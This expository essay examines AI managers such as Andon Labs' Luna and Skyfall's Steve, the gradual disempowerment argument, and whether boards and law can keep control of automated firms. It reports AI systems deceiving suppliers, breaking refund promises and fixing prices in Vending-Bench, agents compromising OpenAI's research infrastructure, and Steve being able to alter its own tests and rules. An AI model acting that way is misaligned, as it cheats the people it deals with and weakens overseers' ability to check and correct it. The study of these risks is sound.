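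The accounts differ on the earlier warnings. The Next Web reports that Luna itself had been issuing warnings and arranging extra training for months. *And finally… misanthropic*, in Scottish Legal News, reports that a member of the lab's staff told Luna that warnings had been issued. Both accounts could be true if Luna had forgotten its warnings as well as the handbook.

### Who decided

Andon Labs announced that, as far as it knew, an AI boss had fired a human employee for the first time. In the TIME article *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, Perrigo (2026) presented the case as an early glimpse of life under an AI boss. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), also attributes the firing to the AI. Andon Labs is more careful in its own account, acknowledging that Luna "needed a nudge from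 us".

Without that nudge, the employee would probably have kept the job, since Luna had let the lateness continue for months. The lab also chose when to raise the matter, and it supplied a new fact after Luna had given a milder answer. A boss might ask an employee whether a colleague is still a good fit. If the employee suggests a warning and the boss replies that warnings have failed, the employee can guess what the boss expects. A model trained to be agreeable may respond to the same cue.

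Luna still had some influence. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the lab, said the lab would overrule Luna only if a decision was illegal or unethical. If Luna had insisted on a warning, the lab would have had to accept it or break its own rule. An easy way to test how much Luna's judgment mattered would be to give copies of the model the same records with differently worded questions. If nearly all recommended dismissal even when the question hinted at leniency, the policy and the facts would explain the result better than the lab's prompting.

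On the available evidence, Andon Labs had both the formal authority and most of the effective control. Unlike Uber's risk team in Krakow, its staff had talked to the worker before anyone decided. Unusually, the people with the right to decide were waiting for the software to reach a conclusion they could probably have reached much earlier. Petersson himself said that a human boss would probably have fired the employee "much sooner".

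The lab also benefits from the story. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market the startup, and admits that his coverage of the dismissal helps to market it. The lab's interest in publicity is a reason to distrust the word "first" and the story's framing, though the lab did publish details that make its AI manager look incompetent.

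### Limits of the model and limits of the shop

Luna chose its stock and staff without being told what or whom to pick, so The Next Web overstates the case when it argues that every important decision Luna has made followed a human prompt. Claw Times, relaying an NBC News report, describes a clearer exception, in which Luna tightened the handbook's rules on phones after seeing a camera image of an employee using one during a quiet hour. Petersson said it felt "dystopian".

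If that account is right, Luna could act on its own when a single picture showed a breach. Lateness was harder because Luna had to compare many shifts over several weeks with a rule written earlier. It lost track of the rule, which Petersson blames on its limited working memory. The lab gave a language model a job that simple software does better. A time clock and a spreadsheet could have counted late arrivals and sent Luna a message after the third, much as Cyberstride flagged a drop in a factory's output. The lab could also have let the staff take card payments.

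Other weaknesses lie more in the model itself. Seymour could not have learned from a spreadsheet that onion futures were illegal, and Luna's first answer was lenient even after it had reread the handbook. Newer models may do better at both. The accounts differ on which model managed the shop. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6 and TechFeed names the later Opus 4.8, possibly because Andon Labs upgraded Luna. If the newer model was already in use when the lateness went unnoticed, a better model alone was not enough to prevent that.

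Models look more capable in simulations. Before Project Vend, Andon Labs built Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs an imaginary vending machine for months of simulated time. In the original version, described by Backlund and Petersson in 2025, agents started with $500 and paid a daily fee of $2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, compared with $844 for one human tester. But its results varied widely, and in one run it mistook the daily fee for a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. Such breakdowns did not coincide with the context window filling up, which suggests that a larger memory would not have prevented all of them.

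Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version of the simulation, puts several agents' vending machines in the same place and lets the agents email and trade with one another. When Anthropic released Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, it reported that the model had beaten its rivals in the Arena by investing heavily for ten simulated months and then focusing on profit. A few weeks later, Luna began spending its $100,000. A high score in the simulation is weak evidence that a model can run a shop, because the simulation has no broken mugs, lost painters or employees who oversleep.

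### From leniency to ruthlessness

Andon Labs expects such gaps to close. Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, a profile on the investor's website, describes the lab's goal as organizations without humans in the loop and calls the safety that humans provide "a mirage". A job listing on the same site calls the first vending machine "a huge hit" and predicts that by 2027 models will be useful without the software that companies now build around them. The machine was popular, but it lost money in its first phase and improved after the lab added more software. At Andon Market, people caught the forgotten policy and guaranteed the staff's wages. The lab may still be right that human checks will not last, since a firm with thinner margins than a research project would have reason to drop them.

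Petersson describes the result less cheerfully than those pages do. LobsterBlog quotes him telling TIME that developers increasingly train models to be ruthless and pursue goals, and that if such models can also fire people, "maybe this is a future humans don't want to live in".

Some evidence of this appeared before Luna's shop opened. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had ended a simulated year on the second version of Vending-Bench with an average of about $8,000, then a record. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, and lied to suppliers to get lower prices. In the Arena it persuaded competitors to fix prices. The model sometimes wrote as though it knew it was in a simulation, so it might treat real customers better.

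Seymour Cash tripled refunds that the shop could not afford, while Opus 4.6 kept money it had promised to return. An owner who checked only the bank balance would have noticed the problem with Seymour but thought Opus was doing well.

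## The gradual disempowerment argument, applied to firms

Andon Labs could close its shop if it stopped trusting Luna, but a society might find it much harder to change course once most of its firms had delegated most of their decisions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that replacing people with AI step by step could end human influence over the economy, culture and the state.

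### A loss of control without a takeover

In gradual disempowerment, each program can do what its owner asks, as the pricing software at German petrol stations apparently did, while the combined result is one that most people would have rejected. Most warnings about losing control of AI instead describe a takeover, in which a system with its own goals deceives people until it is strong enough to defeat them. Making every AI obey its owner might prevent a takeover, but not gradual disempowerment, which requires neither deception nor an AI that seeks power.

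Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may be richer than ever, living on shares or state payments, but they make fewer and fewer important decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because automated firms outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

The argument has six steps, and only some of them concern firms.

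| Step | Where it would have to happen |
|---|---|
| Institutions have served people partly because they needed human labor and judgment | Society as a whole |
| AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute, including for making decisions | Individual firms |
| Competition penalizes firms that keep people in charge | Industries |
| Wages, consumer choice and votes lose force as checks | The wider economy and the state |
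| Losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another | Society as a whole |
| Reversal becomes hard | Firms and society |

Studies of single firms can provide evidence on substitution, competition and reversal, but they can't show that wages no longer give workers influence, because a worker replaced at one firm can still look for a job at another.

### Why institutions have needed people

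People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have a less visible influence, because an organization that can't function without people has to offer them enough to keep them working. Kulveit and colleagues think this influence matters more. In October 1972 Allende had to bargain partly because Chile's truckers could stop food and fuel from moving. With self-driving trucks he could have ignored the truckers, and so could the military government that followed him.

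Firms also depend on people as customers. Consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of American GDP, and pay for labor has stayed near 60 percent for more than a century.

One objection is that how well people are treated doesn't always depend on whether they are needed. Plantation owners depended entirely on the people they enslaved, and modern states support many pensioners who no longer work. Kulveit and colleagues accept that being needed has never guaranteed good treatment. They claim only that dependence limits how badly people can be treated, since a system that fails to meet basic human needs eventually collapses. The pensioners are harder to account for. They vote, and they have working relatives who expect to retire, so their protection may rest on other people's usefulness. But it may also rest on law and habit, which could outlast that usefulness. Nobody has seen a society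 in which most people's work was unnecessary, so we can't settle the question from history.

### Substitution, including for judgment

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work that required more judgment, such as deciding what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over the judgment too. A firm needs years to train an expert but can copy a program for the cost of the computing. The researchers also predict that firms and workers will stop investing in skills they expect AI to make obsolete, so human expertise could shrink before AI can replace it.

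The historical record is the best argument against this step. Tractors, assembly lines and computers each eliminated huge numbers of jobs, yet living standards rose and labor kept its share of income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those machines left plenty for people to do. In their simplified model, inspired by the work of economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it can do them all. Better machines at first make the remaining human tasks more valuable, but eventually too many workers compete for too few of them. The model assumes that AI will reach full automation by a fixed date, which is the main point in dispute, but it does show that rising wages today are weak evidence about wages after that date.

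Other critics expect human work to change rather than disappear. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a growing share of people's jobs will consist of controlling AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that this arrangement would last. In its model, people learn to check work by doing it. As agents take over the routine tasks, people get less practice, their expertise declines and checking the agents becomes more expensive. The paper calls keeping a human in the loop "a profoundly fragile regime". Firms could train people in simulations, but in the model this brings trainees only up to the current state of knowledge, because AI can learn any task that a simulation reproduces perfectly. The claim that people lose expertise as they get less practice resembles the conjecture that Amazon's buyers would get worse at overrides,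 and it also lacks direct evidence.

Customers might also pay extra for human work. This premium is hard to measure because, as *Creative destruction* (2026) points out, no ordinary market has products that differ only in whether people helped make them.

### How much firms delegate now

For now, the evidence favors those who expect human roles to persist. Much of it comes from AI developers, who have the best tools and a strong reason to use them. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* gives the company's earlier figures as 25 percent in October 2024 and 50 percent in the fall of 2025. Human developers review the code.

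Google's AI lab, DeepMind, reported in October 2026 that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt. The figure comes from *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on a new model. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) reports that AI was making 91.3 percent of code changes by September, but that the lab counted only 11.9 percent of merge requests (proposals to add changes to the shared code) as fully autonomous. To qualify, a request had to involve fewer than three rounds of human instruction.

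That threshold measures how often people spoke to the agent, which is a poor guide to who had effective control. An engineer who gives one precise instruction and checks the result may determine everything important about a change, yet the lab would count the change as autonomous. Another engineer might send six messages without understanding the code. The figure does show that people at a leading lab rarely give the agent a task and leave it to work alone.

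OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organization used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. Until June, agents had worked less in total than people. When agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had intervened at least once in more than half of the cases. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People still set priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

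Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that by November OpenAI's agents were completing 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, but failing 75 percent of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of trained models. The company still described people as central to AI development. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether agents could invent a training technique as good as one in a recent human-written paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human technique's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

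The boundary is moving, though. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own, and that he said Google would never fully give up human oversight. That promise protects people's formal authority, but whether they keep effective control depends on how much they can check as the work speeds up.

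Kulveit and colleagues propose two measures that would be better indicators of control than the share of code: the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount of money AI spends unsupervised. Neither seems to exist for the economy as a whole. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports something close to the second, that agents already control part of the computing used to develop the next Gemini models. Allocating scarce computing among experiments is a management decision, but its importance depends on how much of the computing the agents control and who sets the limit.

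### Two competing firms

A firm could keep people in charge even if AI makes good decisions. But Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that maintain strict human oversight to fall behind rivals that let AI decide, possibly until they can no longer compete.

Suppose two distributors of machine parts each get 1,000 requests for a quote every week and use software to write the quotes. Each request becomes a sale worth $40 unless the customer leaves. Two percent of quotes contain a mistake that costs the firm $500, such as a promise to supply a part that doesn't fit. Firm A has a person approve every quote, which costs $2 per quote and catches 60 percent of the mistakes. Firm B sends its quotes immediately, and A's impatient customers buy from B.

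Without approval, a firm that keeps its 1,000 customers earns $40,000 and loses $10,000 to mistakes, leaving $30,000. If both firms require approval, neither is slower than the other. Each loses only $4,000 to mistakes and spends $2,000 on review, leaving $34,000.

| Weekly profit | If 5% of customers won't wait | If 20% won't wait |
|---|---|---|
| Both require approval | $34,000 each | $34,000 each |
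| Only A requires approval | A: $32,200; B: $31,500 | A: $26,800; B: $36,000 |
| Neither requires approval | $30,000 each | $30,000 each |

Approval saves A $6 a quote in mistakes and costs $2, for a net gain of $4. A customer who leaves costs A $36, so approval pays against an automated rival as long as fewer than 4/36, or about 11 percent, of customers leave. When 5 percent leave, A does better than B, and B would gain by copying A.

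When 20 percent leave because of the delay, each firm earns more without approval whatever its rival does, so both drop it and end up with $30,000 instead of $34,000. Both owners would have preferred that both firms keep their reviewers, but either would earn less by being the only one to do so.

Whether approval is worth keeping also depends on how often the software makes mistakes and how much each one costs. If better software cuts the mistake rate to 0.5 percent, approval saves $1.50 a quote but still costs $2, so a firm should drop it even if no customers leave over the delay. If each of those rarer mistakes costs $5,000, approval is worth keeping until the delay drives away about 43 percent of customers. Competition should therefore remove people first from frequent decisions where mistakes cost little, and last from rare decisions where mistakes cost a lot.

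Whether a firm keeps approval also depends on who pays for the mistakes. Suppose the mistake rate is 2 percent again, but customers bear $400 of each $500 loss. Approval costs $2 a quote and prevents $6 of harm, but it now saves the firm only $1.20, so the firm drops it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* recommends strict liability, which makes a firm pay for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless, because the firm would then have a reason to spend more on checking.

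A firm can also review some decisions and not others, so the choice is less stark than the example suggests. Suppose the software can identify the riskiest tenth of quotes and these contain 80 percent of the mistakes. If A reviews only those, and 20 percent of the delayed customers leave, it earns about $34,400 a week even against a fully automated rival. That is more than it could earn if both firms had people approve every quote. A firm therefore loses much more to competition by slowly approving every quote than by having people review some of them. But the software chooses which 100 quotes A's staff see, and they no longer see the other 900.

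### Whether customers would still direct production

One objection to the argument is that a fully automated distributor would still need someone to buy its parts. If people have money to spend, firms will compete to please them whether or not those firms employ anyone. The objection accepts that people may lose their jobs and their control over most business decisions, but holds that they would still determine what the economy produces.

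Kulveit and colleagues answer that most people have money because they work. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models what happens when firms replace workers who are also their customers. Suppose ten firms sell to the same town. Replacing one worker saves a firm $30,000 a year, but the worker then spends less, which costs each of the ten firms $5,000. The firm that replaced the worker still gains $25,000. If every firm replaces one worker, each saves $30,000 but loses $50,000, leaving it $20,000 worse off. A single firm serving the whole town would keep the worker, because it would bear the full $50,000 loss itself. The model therefore predicts the worst over-automation in industries with many small competitors rather than at dominant technology companies.

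The trap depends on laid-off workers failing to replace their income, and the model covers one industry of identical firms for a single period. The model also fits the gradual disempowerment argument imperfectly. Owners in the model lose money too when their customers become poorer, so they have a reason to support taxes or payments that keep people spending. The gradual disempowerment argument therefore needs a further step, in which firms stop needing human customers.

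Kulveit and colleagues cite a scenario by Critch and Russell in which automated companies come to prefer each other as trading partners because they can close deals faster with one another. Eventually a group of them supplies everything the group needs, from energy to machine parts, and has no commercial reason to protect people. Nothing like this closed group exists today. AI agents have traded with one another in simulations such as Vending-Bench Arena, but they were running vending machines meant to sell snacks to people.

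People could also keep their purchasing power by owning the automated firms, as many retirees already live on investments. In reply, Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocrats lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting with most of the wealth. But the comparison can also support the opposite conclusion, since many aristocrats remained comfortable and most other people eventually gained. Losing relative power to people who then prosper is different from losing it to machines whose activity may benefit nobody, so the strength of the comparison depends largely on whether AI systems could have interests that matter in their own right. Income from shares would not guarantee control either, because a shareholder can collect dividends from a company whose decisions she can't follow.

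### Whether the law can bind all competitors at once

In the two-firm example, a law requiring approval would raise both firms' profits from $30,000 to $34,000 when 20 percent of customers are impatient, because neither firm would lose customers to a faster rival. *The AI Layoff Trap* reaches a similar conclusion about layoffs. A voluntary agreement would fail because each firm gains by breaking it, so restraint has to be compulsory. The EU's Platform Work Directive already takes this approach by requiring every platform to have a person decide on account closures.

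Kulveit and colleagues favor such rules but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a rule costs firms, the more they gain by evading it. If A obeys the approval law and B only pretends to, B makes $36,000 instead of $34,000. B could pretend by employing people who approve every quote without reading it, and an Amsterdam court suspected Uber's risk team of doing something similar. Countries also compete, so one that requires approval may lose business to one that doesn't, and the most powerful economies could end up being those where people have the least say.

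This objection to regulation is strongest for goods that customers can buy anywhere. Drivers buy petrol locally and landlords can't move apartment buildings abroad, so governments can regulate pricing software for fuel and rent without fearing that the whole industry will leave. Online services and AI development can move more easily, so competition between countries is a serious problem for regulating them.

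A government must also want to regulate on people's behalf. States have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that a state that lived on taxes from AI profits would need them less. They compare it to states that live on oil revenue, which can buy the loyalty of important supporters and depend less on taxpayers' consent. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has stayed one, so established institutions can survive a large income that doesn't come from citizens' work, although Norway still needs its citizens for nearly everything else.

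### Whether AI advisers would strengthen oversight

AI can also help people supervise. A director, regulator or union official with a capable AI adviser could examine far more decisions than she could alone. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the adviser would make the boss more likely to be informed, and so better able to use her formal authority. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates that represent people's interests and can keep up with automated competitors.

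A boss who relies on an adviser may become less able to manage without one. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines a person's loss, judged by her original goals, as how well she could have done alone before she had the adviser, minus how well she can expect to do now that the adviser influences her actions. Under an assumption about how that influence works, the value she can secure while ignoring the advice falls as the influence grows, even though her goals stay the same. A fixed limit on the influence also limits this part of the loss, and an adviser that really serves her goals reduces the total.

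For example, a purchasing manager might follow an AI's advice on suppliers for three years and do well. If she then suspects that it favors one supplier, she may no longer know anyone at the others. She could ask a second AI, but one built on the same model might miss the same problem, as Seymour Cash apparently did when it reviewed Claudius's requests.

Evidence from real use so far concerns individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes itself as the first systematic large-scale study of disempowerment in conversations with AI assistants. It found cases in which assistants wrote complete scripts for personal decisions involving users' values, and users appeared to follow the scripts word for word. In data from user feedback, potentially disempowering conversations became more common over time, though the reasons are uncertain. Managers may well treat business advice in the same way, but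 their colleagues, auditors and competitors can notice a bad decision.

### How losses could spread and become hard to reverse

If the economy stopped serving people, they might hope that governments or public opinion would correct it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between these institutions can do harm as easily as good. The tobacco industry used its profits for decades to influence laws and attitudes. Firms that profit from automation could similarly lobby against limits on it, then use the further profits to lobby harder.

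Fixing a problem in one part of society can also create one elsewhere. If a government taxes automated firms and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need. But they then rely on the state for that income, and the state no longer needs the taxes on their work. A later government could cut the payments, and strikes would put little pressure on it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and similar scenarios, notes that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. That assumption needs more support than it usually gets, because advanced AI requires chip factories, power stations and stable laws, which a society with failing institutions might not be able to maintain. Setbacks could also give people time to react. This objection is strong against scenarios in which institutions decay, but weaker against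 relative disempowerment, in which the economy works very well and people matter less to it.

OpenAI provides recent evidence on reversal, because people there could still stop work that mattered to the company despite intense competition. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

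A narrower restriction that August had less effect. OpenAI required researchers to use its Astra model only in more secure environments, because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the training projects that OpenAI analyzed used 59.2 percent less computing on Astra-class models. Researchers moved much of their work to other models, which offset about 85 percent of that drop. The restriction therefore barely reduced the projects' total computing, though it may have achieved its security purpose.

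OpenAI also describes a small, ordinary kind of dependence. Several of its teams held office hours to help researchers with faulty experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers asked agents instead, and one team ended its sessions to work on other improvements. The decision was sensible, and the team could easily restart the sessions next month, but after several years it might have to find people who still knew the answers.

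### Models, measurements and what would count against the hypothesis

Dates and probabilities for gradual disempowerment are still speculative. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates institutions that use AI at least as capable as people. These institutions bypass human deliberation because it is slow, and people's ability to contest decisions declines until rebuilding it becomes impractical. This takes 15 to 20 years in the simulation, or 25 to 35 if people have formal ways to challenge decisions and the rules reserve some attention for important long-term problems. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how fast abilities fade. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's personal judgment from 2024 that there was a 50 percent chance people would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to their extinction.

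As a remedy, Sahoo proposes reserving some decisions for people even when machines would decide faster, so that the ability to deliberate doesn't fade from disuse. A firm could do something similar, but in a competitive industry it would have to accept the extra cost or persuade a government to impose the same cost on its competitors.

Better data could replace some of these assumptions. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking how far AI has automated AI research, including the share of research spending that goes to capital, and whether oversight keeps pace. They note that most existing data come from capability tests, which may not reflect how companies use the systems.

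Even with good data, the hypothesis is hard to test because it predicts prosperity at first. Kulveit and colleagues expect that strong growth could hide the loss of human influence, and in their illustrative model, wages rise before they collapse. Prosperity in the next few years would therefore fit the hypothesis about as well as hardship would. Evidence against it would have to come from industries where AI can already do nearly all the work, including making the decisions.

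The claim about competition would be doubtful if firms in such industries kept meaningful human review for years without a legal requirement and still held their market share against automated rivals. If AI could do most jobs and labor still earned around 60 percent of national income, the claim about wages would be wrong or at least much too early. If a state came to rely on taxes from AI profits but still changed its policies when voters demanded it, that would be evidence against the political step. The claim that losses reinforce one another would be weaker if layoffs repeatedly led to effective new laws rather than to more successful lobbying by the firms that laid people off.

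Reversal may be the easiest step to test. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls disempowerment permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. A distributor could switch off its quoting software for one day every few months and record how many quotes its staff completed and how many were wrong. If staff performed about as well each year while the software took over more of the normal work, the firm could still take its decisions back. If they went from finishing most of the quotes to almost none, the firm would be losing that option, even if its profits had risen every year.

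## Whether owners and boards can control an automated company

Shareholders keep formal authority over a company even after it has automated every job. Andon Labs, which employed the staff of Luna's shop and could have closed it, is a small example. Their formal authority is the basis for a common reply to the gradual disempowerment argument, that automation may take power from workers and managers but leaves it with the firm's owners. Whether owners also have effective control depends on how their instructions reach the software and how they learn what it does.

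### From shareholders to software

Delaware is the legal home of about two-thirds of the largest American companies. In a Delaware corporation, shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint officers such as the chief executive, and the officers hire everyone else. Shareholders can't order a manager to change a price or an algorithm. If they dislike how the company is run, they can replace the board, sell their shares or sometimes sue.

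Delaware's corporation statute puts the business under the board's direction and requires every director to be a natural person. Shareholders therefore can't elect software to the board, though directors may consult it freely. Fagan (2026) notes in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that International Holding Company, a large firm in the United Arab Emirates, has experimented with an AI observer on its board.

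Directors work part-time. Suppose ten of them each give a company 250 hours a year, and its software makes ten million decisions a year. Even if they divided the decisions among themselves and spent all their hours reviewing them, they would have less than a second for each one. They have to rely on reports, and the law accepts this.

### What directors must watch and whom they may trust

Allis-Chalmers, a machinery maker with more than 31,000 employees, pleaded guilty to fixing prices with its competitors, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. In 1963 Delaware's supreme court sided with the directors, holding that they could trust their subordinates until they had cause for suspicion.

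A 1996 case about the health care company Caremark added a duty for directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings legal problems to their attention. They are liable if they knowingly fail to set one up, or if they have one and ignore its warnings. Shareholders rarely win these cases, because they must show bad faith, not just carelessness. But in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no regular process for hearing about food safety. Directors of an automated company might face a similar suit if they never asked for reports on its software.

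A company's reporting system can miss important risks. Knight Capital reviewed its controls every year, but none of the reviews covered a malfunctioning router. A board in that position could lose the company hundreds of millions of dollars without breaching its duty. When directors breach that duty, they normally owe damages to the company, so the duty does little for customers or workers harmed by the software.

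Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, on officers and employees, and on outside experts chosen with reasonable care. The statute does not mention software, but a program's output might count as a company record, or an officer might present it as her own report. Fagan argues that directors should be free to trust a subordinate, "whether human or algorithmic", as long as they have good-faith reasons for confidence. He also cites the legal scholar Katja Langenbucher, who argues that a board delegating decisions to AI must keep some discretion to overrule it.

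### Whether better machines make oversight redundant

Fagan expects board oversight to erode as machines improve. His example is a company whose software prepares tax returns and updates its own advice when the tax code changes. At first, the board might have human specialists check the updates. Once the software outperforms those specialists, he argues, directors could meet their duty by making sure it stays better than people, perhaps just by confirming that someone has installed the latest version, much as nobody expects an accountant to check a pocket calculator by hand. Machines may also come to do the monitoring better than directors. Fagan concludes that whether a company can run without human oversight depends on technical feasibility, and is probably a matter of time.

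The first weak point in Fagan's argument is the inference that human review becomes redundant once software makes fewer mistakes than the reviewer. A specialist who makes more mistakes than the software can still catch its mistakes if hers are different. Suppose the software misreads one rule change in 100, the specialist misreads five in 100, and their errors are independent. Both then misread the same change only once in 2,000 changes, though she raises about five false alarms for every real error she catches. If the software improves to one error in 10,000, she raises more than 500 false alarms for each real error, and a board could sensibly stop paying for the check. Fagan is therefore probably right that review will become redundant for tasks like this one, though later than he suggests.

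Directors also have to know whether the software is still better than people, which is harder once the company has dismissed its specialists. For tax returns, the tax authority's corrections provide an outside test. A decision to enter a new market has no such test, or gets one only years later. Someone also has to decide how much legal risk the company should take, because two equally accurate programs could differ in how often they claim doubtful deductions.

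Directors can oversee a company less without losing control of it. An accountant who never checks her calculator still controls the accounts, because the calculator does what she wants. As Ashby showed, a perfect regulator gives complete control to whoever sets its target. Directors lose control when the software stops serving their goals, or when those goals become outdated, and they can't detect or correct the problem. The technical feasibility of automating a company does not establish either condition.

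Fagan observes that no corporation today has eliminated managers' discretion, because circumstances change in ways nobody foresees. He expects companies to move the parts that can run on fixed rules into separate entities. If so, a parent company's board might keep all its formal powers but have fewer and fewer decisions to make.

### Skyfall AI buys three businesses

In July 2026 the startup Skyfall AI announced that it would put an AI in charge of a real company. According to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026), Skyfall planned to spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail business and double its revenue within six months. The AI would control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. People would keep only legal and regulatory duties, such as signing the purchase documents, setting up bank accounts and filing taxes. BetaKit's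 *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* (2026) reports that Skyfall wanted a business run by its owner or by one to five workers, who would receive a "generous departure package". Co-founder Sam Pasupalak acknowledged that the technology could not replace people in managing business relationships.

By 9 November Skyfall had bought three businesses, which it runs with a network of AI agents called Steve. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that one has increased its monthly revenue by 127.7 percent, that another is 3 percent below its level at purchase, and that the third is too new to judge. Skyfall describes the second as stable after five years of decline. The first result is less impressive than it looks because the growth took place over a quarter, while Skyfall says only that Steve had run the business for "over two months",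 so some of the growth may have come before Steve took over. Revenue can also rise while profit falls, for example if the AI spends heavily on advertising.

The human role is larger than in the July plan. An owner sets Steve's goals and makes the most important decisions. Before an agent acts, a program called the policy engine checks the type of decision, the money involved and the effect on customers. It then allows the action, allows it and notifies the owner, holds it for approval, or blocks it. For instance, an owner might allow refunds of up to $30 and require approval for larger ones.

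A limit like this depends on how the rule is written. If the engine looks at each refund separately, Steve could give one customer four refunds of $25 without asking. The engine applies rules the system has learned as well as those the owner wrote.

Steve can also rewrite its own code. During a website update, two agents kept passing the same task back and forth, and one of them lacked the access to finish it. Steve changed its rules so that a coordinating agent now settles such disputes. This repair was useful, but Steve can also change which tests it uses to check its results. Skyfall says the owner's rules govern all these changes. An owner who judges Steve by those tests would still be safer if she alone could change them.

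Skyfall can stop Steve at any time because it owns both the businesses and the software. Another company that used Steve would have to rely on Skyfall to explain or repair it. If Steve harmed a customer, the business would normally pay first, from its own assets. Skyfall could lose its investment, and a court might hold it directly liable for negligent design. Current law allows the arrangement because people still own the businesses and hold any offices the law reserves for humans.

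Skyfall calls Steve the world's first AI chief executive. Two companies made similar appointments earlier, but PYMNTS notes that human executives still made the major decisions. Skyfall says its owners do the same. It now plans to spend $2 million on five more startups that would run "100% autonomously".

### A company without members

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that an American company could have no human owner. As Fagan explains, the method uses a limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners are called members and can set most of its rules by contract. One person forms an LLC, adopts an operating agreement that commits the LLC to do whatever a particular program specifies, and then withdraws. Under the uniform act, a model law for the states, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members, but this rule is not mandatory, so the operating agreement might override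 it.

Delaware wrote its own LLC statute, which defines an LLC as having at least one member. A company that loses its last member must dissolve unless a new member joins under the statute or the company's agreement. Bayern's method therefore looks doubtful there. Fagan thinks existing law probably prohibits companies without human managers, though he considers an LLC the form most likely to succeed.

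Nobody inside a memberless company would have the formal authority to stop it. A court could order it to dissolve, its bank could freeze its account, or a hosting company could shut down its servers. People it harmed could claim the company's assets, but to get more they would have to find and sue its creator and show a sufficient connection. Fagan proposes that if an autonomous program can't be traced to an owner, it should go to the first party that gains access and takes custody. The government could pay a bounty if the program were worth too little to justify the effort.

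He worries about taxes in particular. If an owned and an ownerless tax-preparation service each make $100,000 in profit and only the owned one pays the 21 percent federal corporate tax, the ownerless one has $21,000 more to spend on lower prices. Ownerless services could then drive out owned ones. The ownership reply would fail completely in such a market, because the most successful companies would have no owners. For now, people have a good reason not to create such companies, since anyone who really gives up ownership also gives up the profits.

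### Companies designed for AI managers

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which AIs would run and identifiable people would own. The proposal is meant to address the difficulty of identifying AI agents. An agent can make 17 copies of itself, hire agents from other vendors and delete them all an hour later, so a victim may never learn which agent did the damage or whom it worked for.

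An A-corp would have a secret digital key. Its owner would give the key to an AI manager, which could then spend the company's money and sign contracts. The manager could issue narrower permissions to other agents, such as the right to inspect a network without changing it or to make purchases of up to $100. Each action would carry a digital signature, so investigators could follow the signatures from the agent that acted back to the company and its owner.

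Owners would usually lose no more than their investment, as in an ordinary corporation. Courts could make them pay more if they had given the company too little money, mixed its funds with their own or used it to commit fraud. They would also be liable for wrongs they ordered themselves. Arbel and colleagues expect the threat of damages to restrain the AI managers, even if obeying the law is not one of the managers' goals. They reason that an A-corp that loses its money can no longer pay for the computing its agents need.

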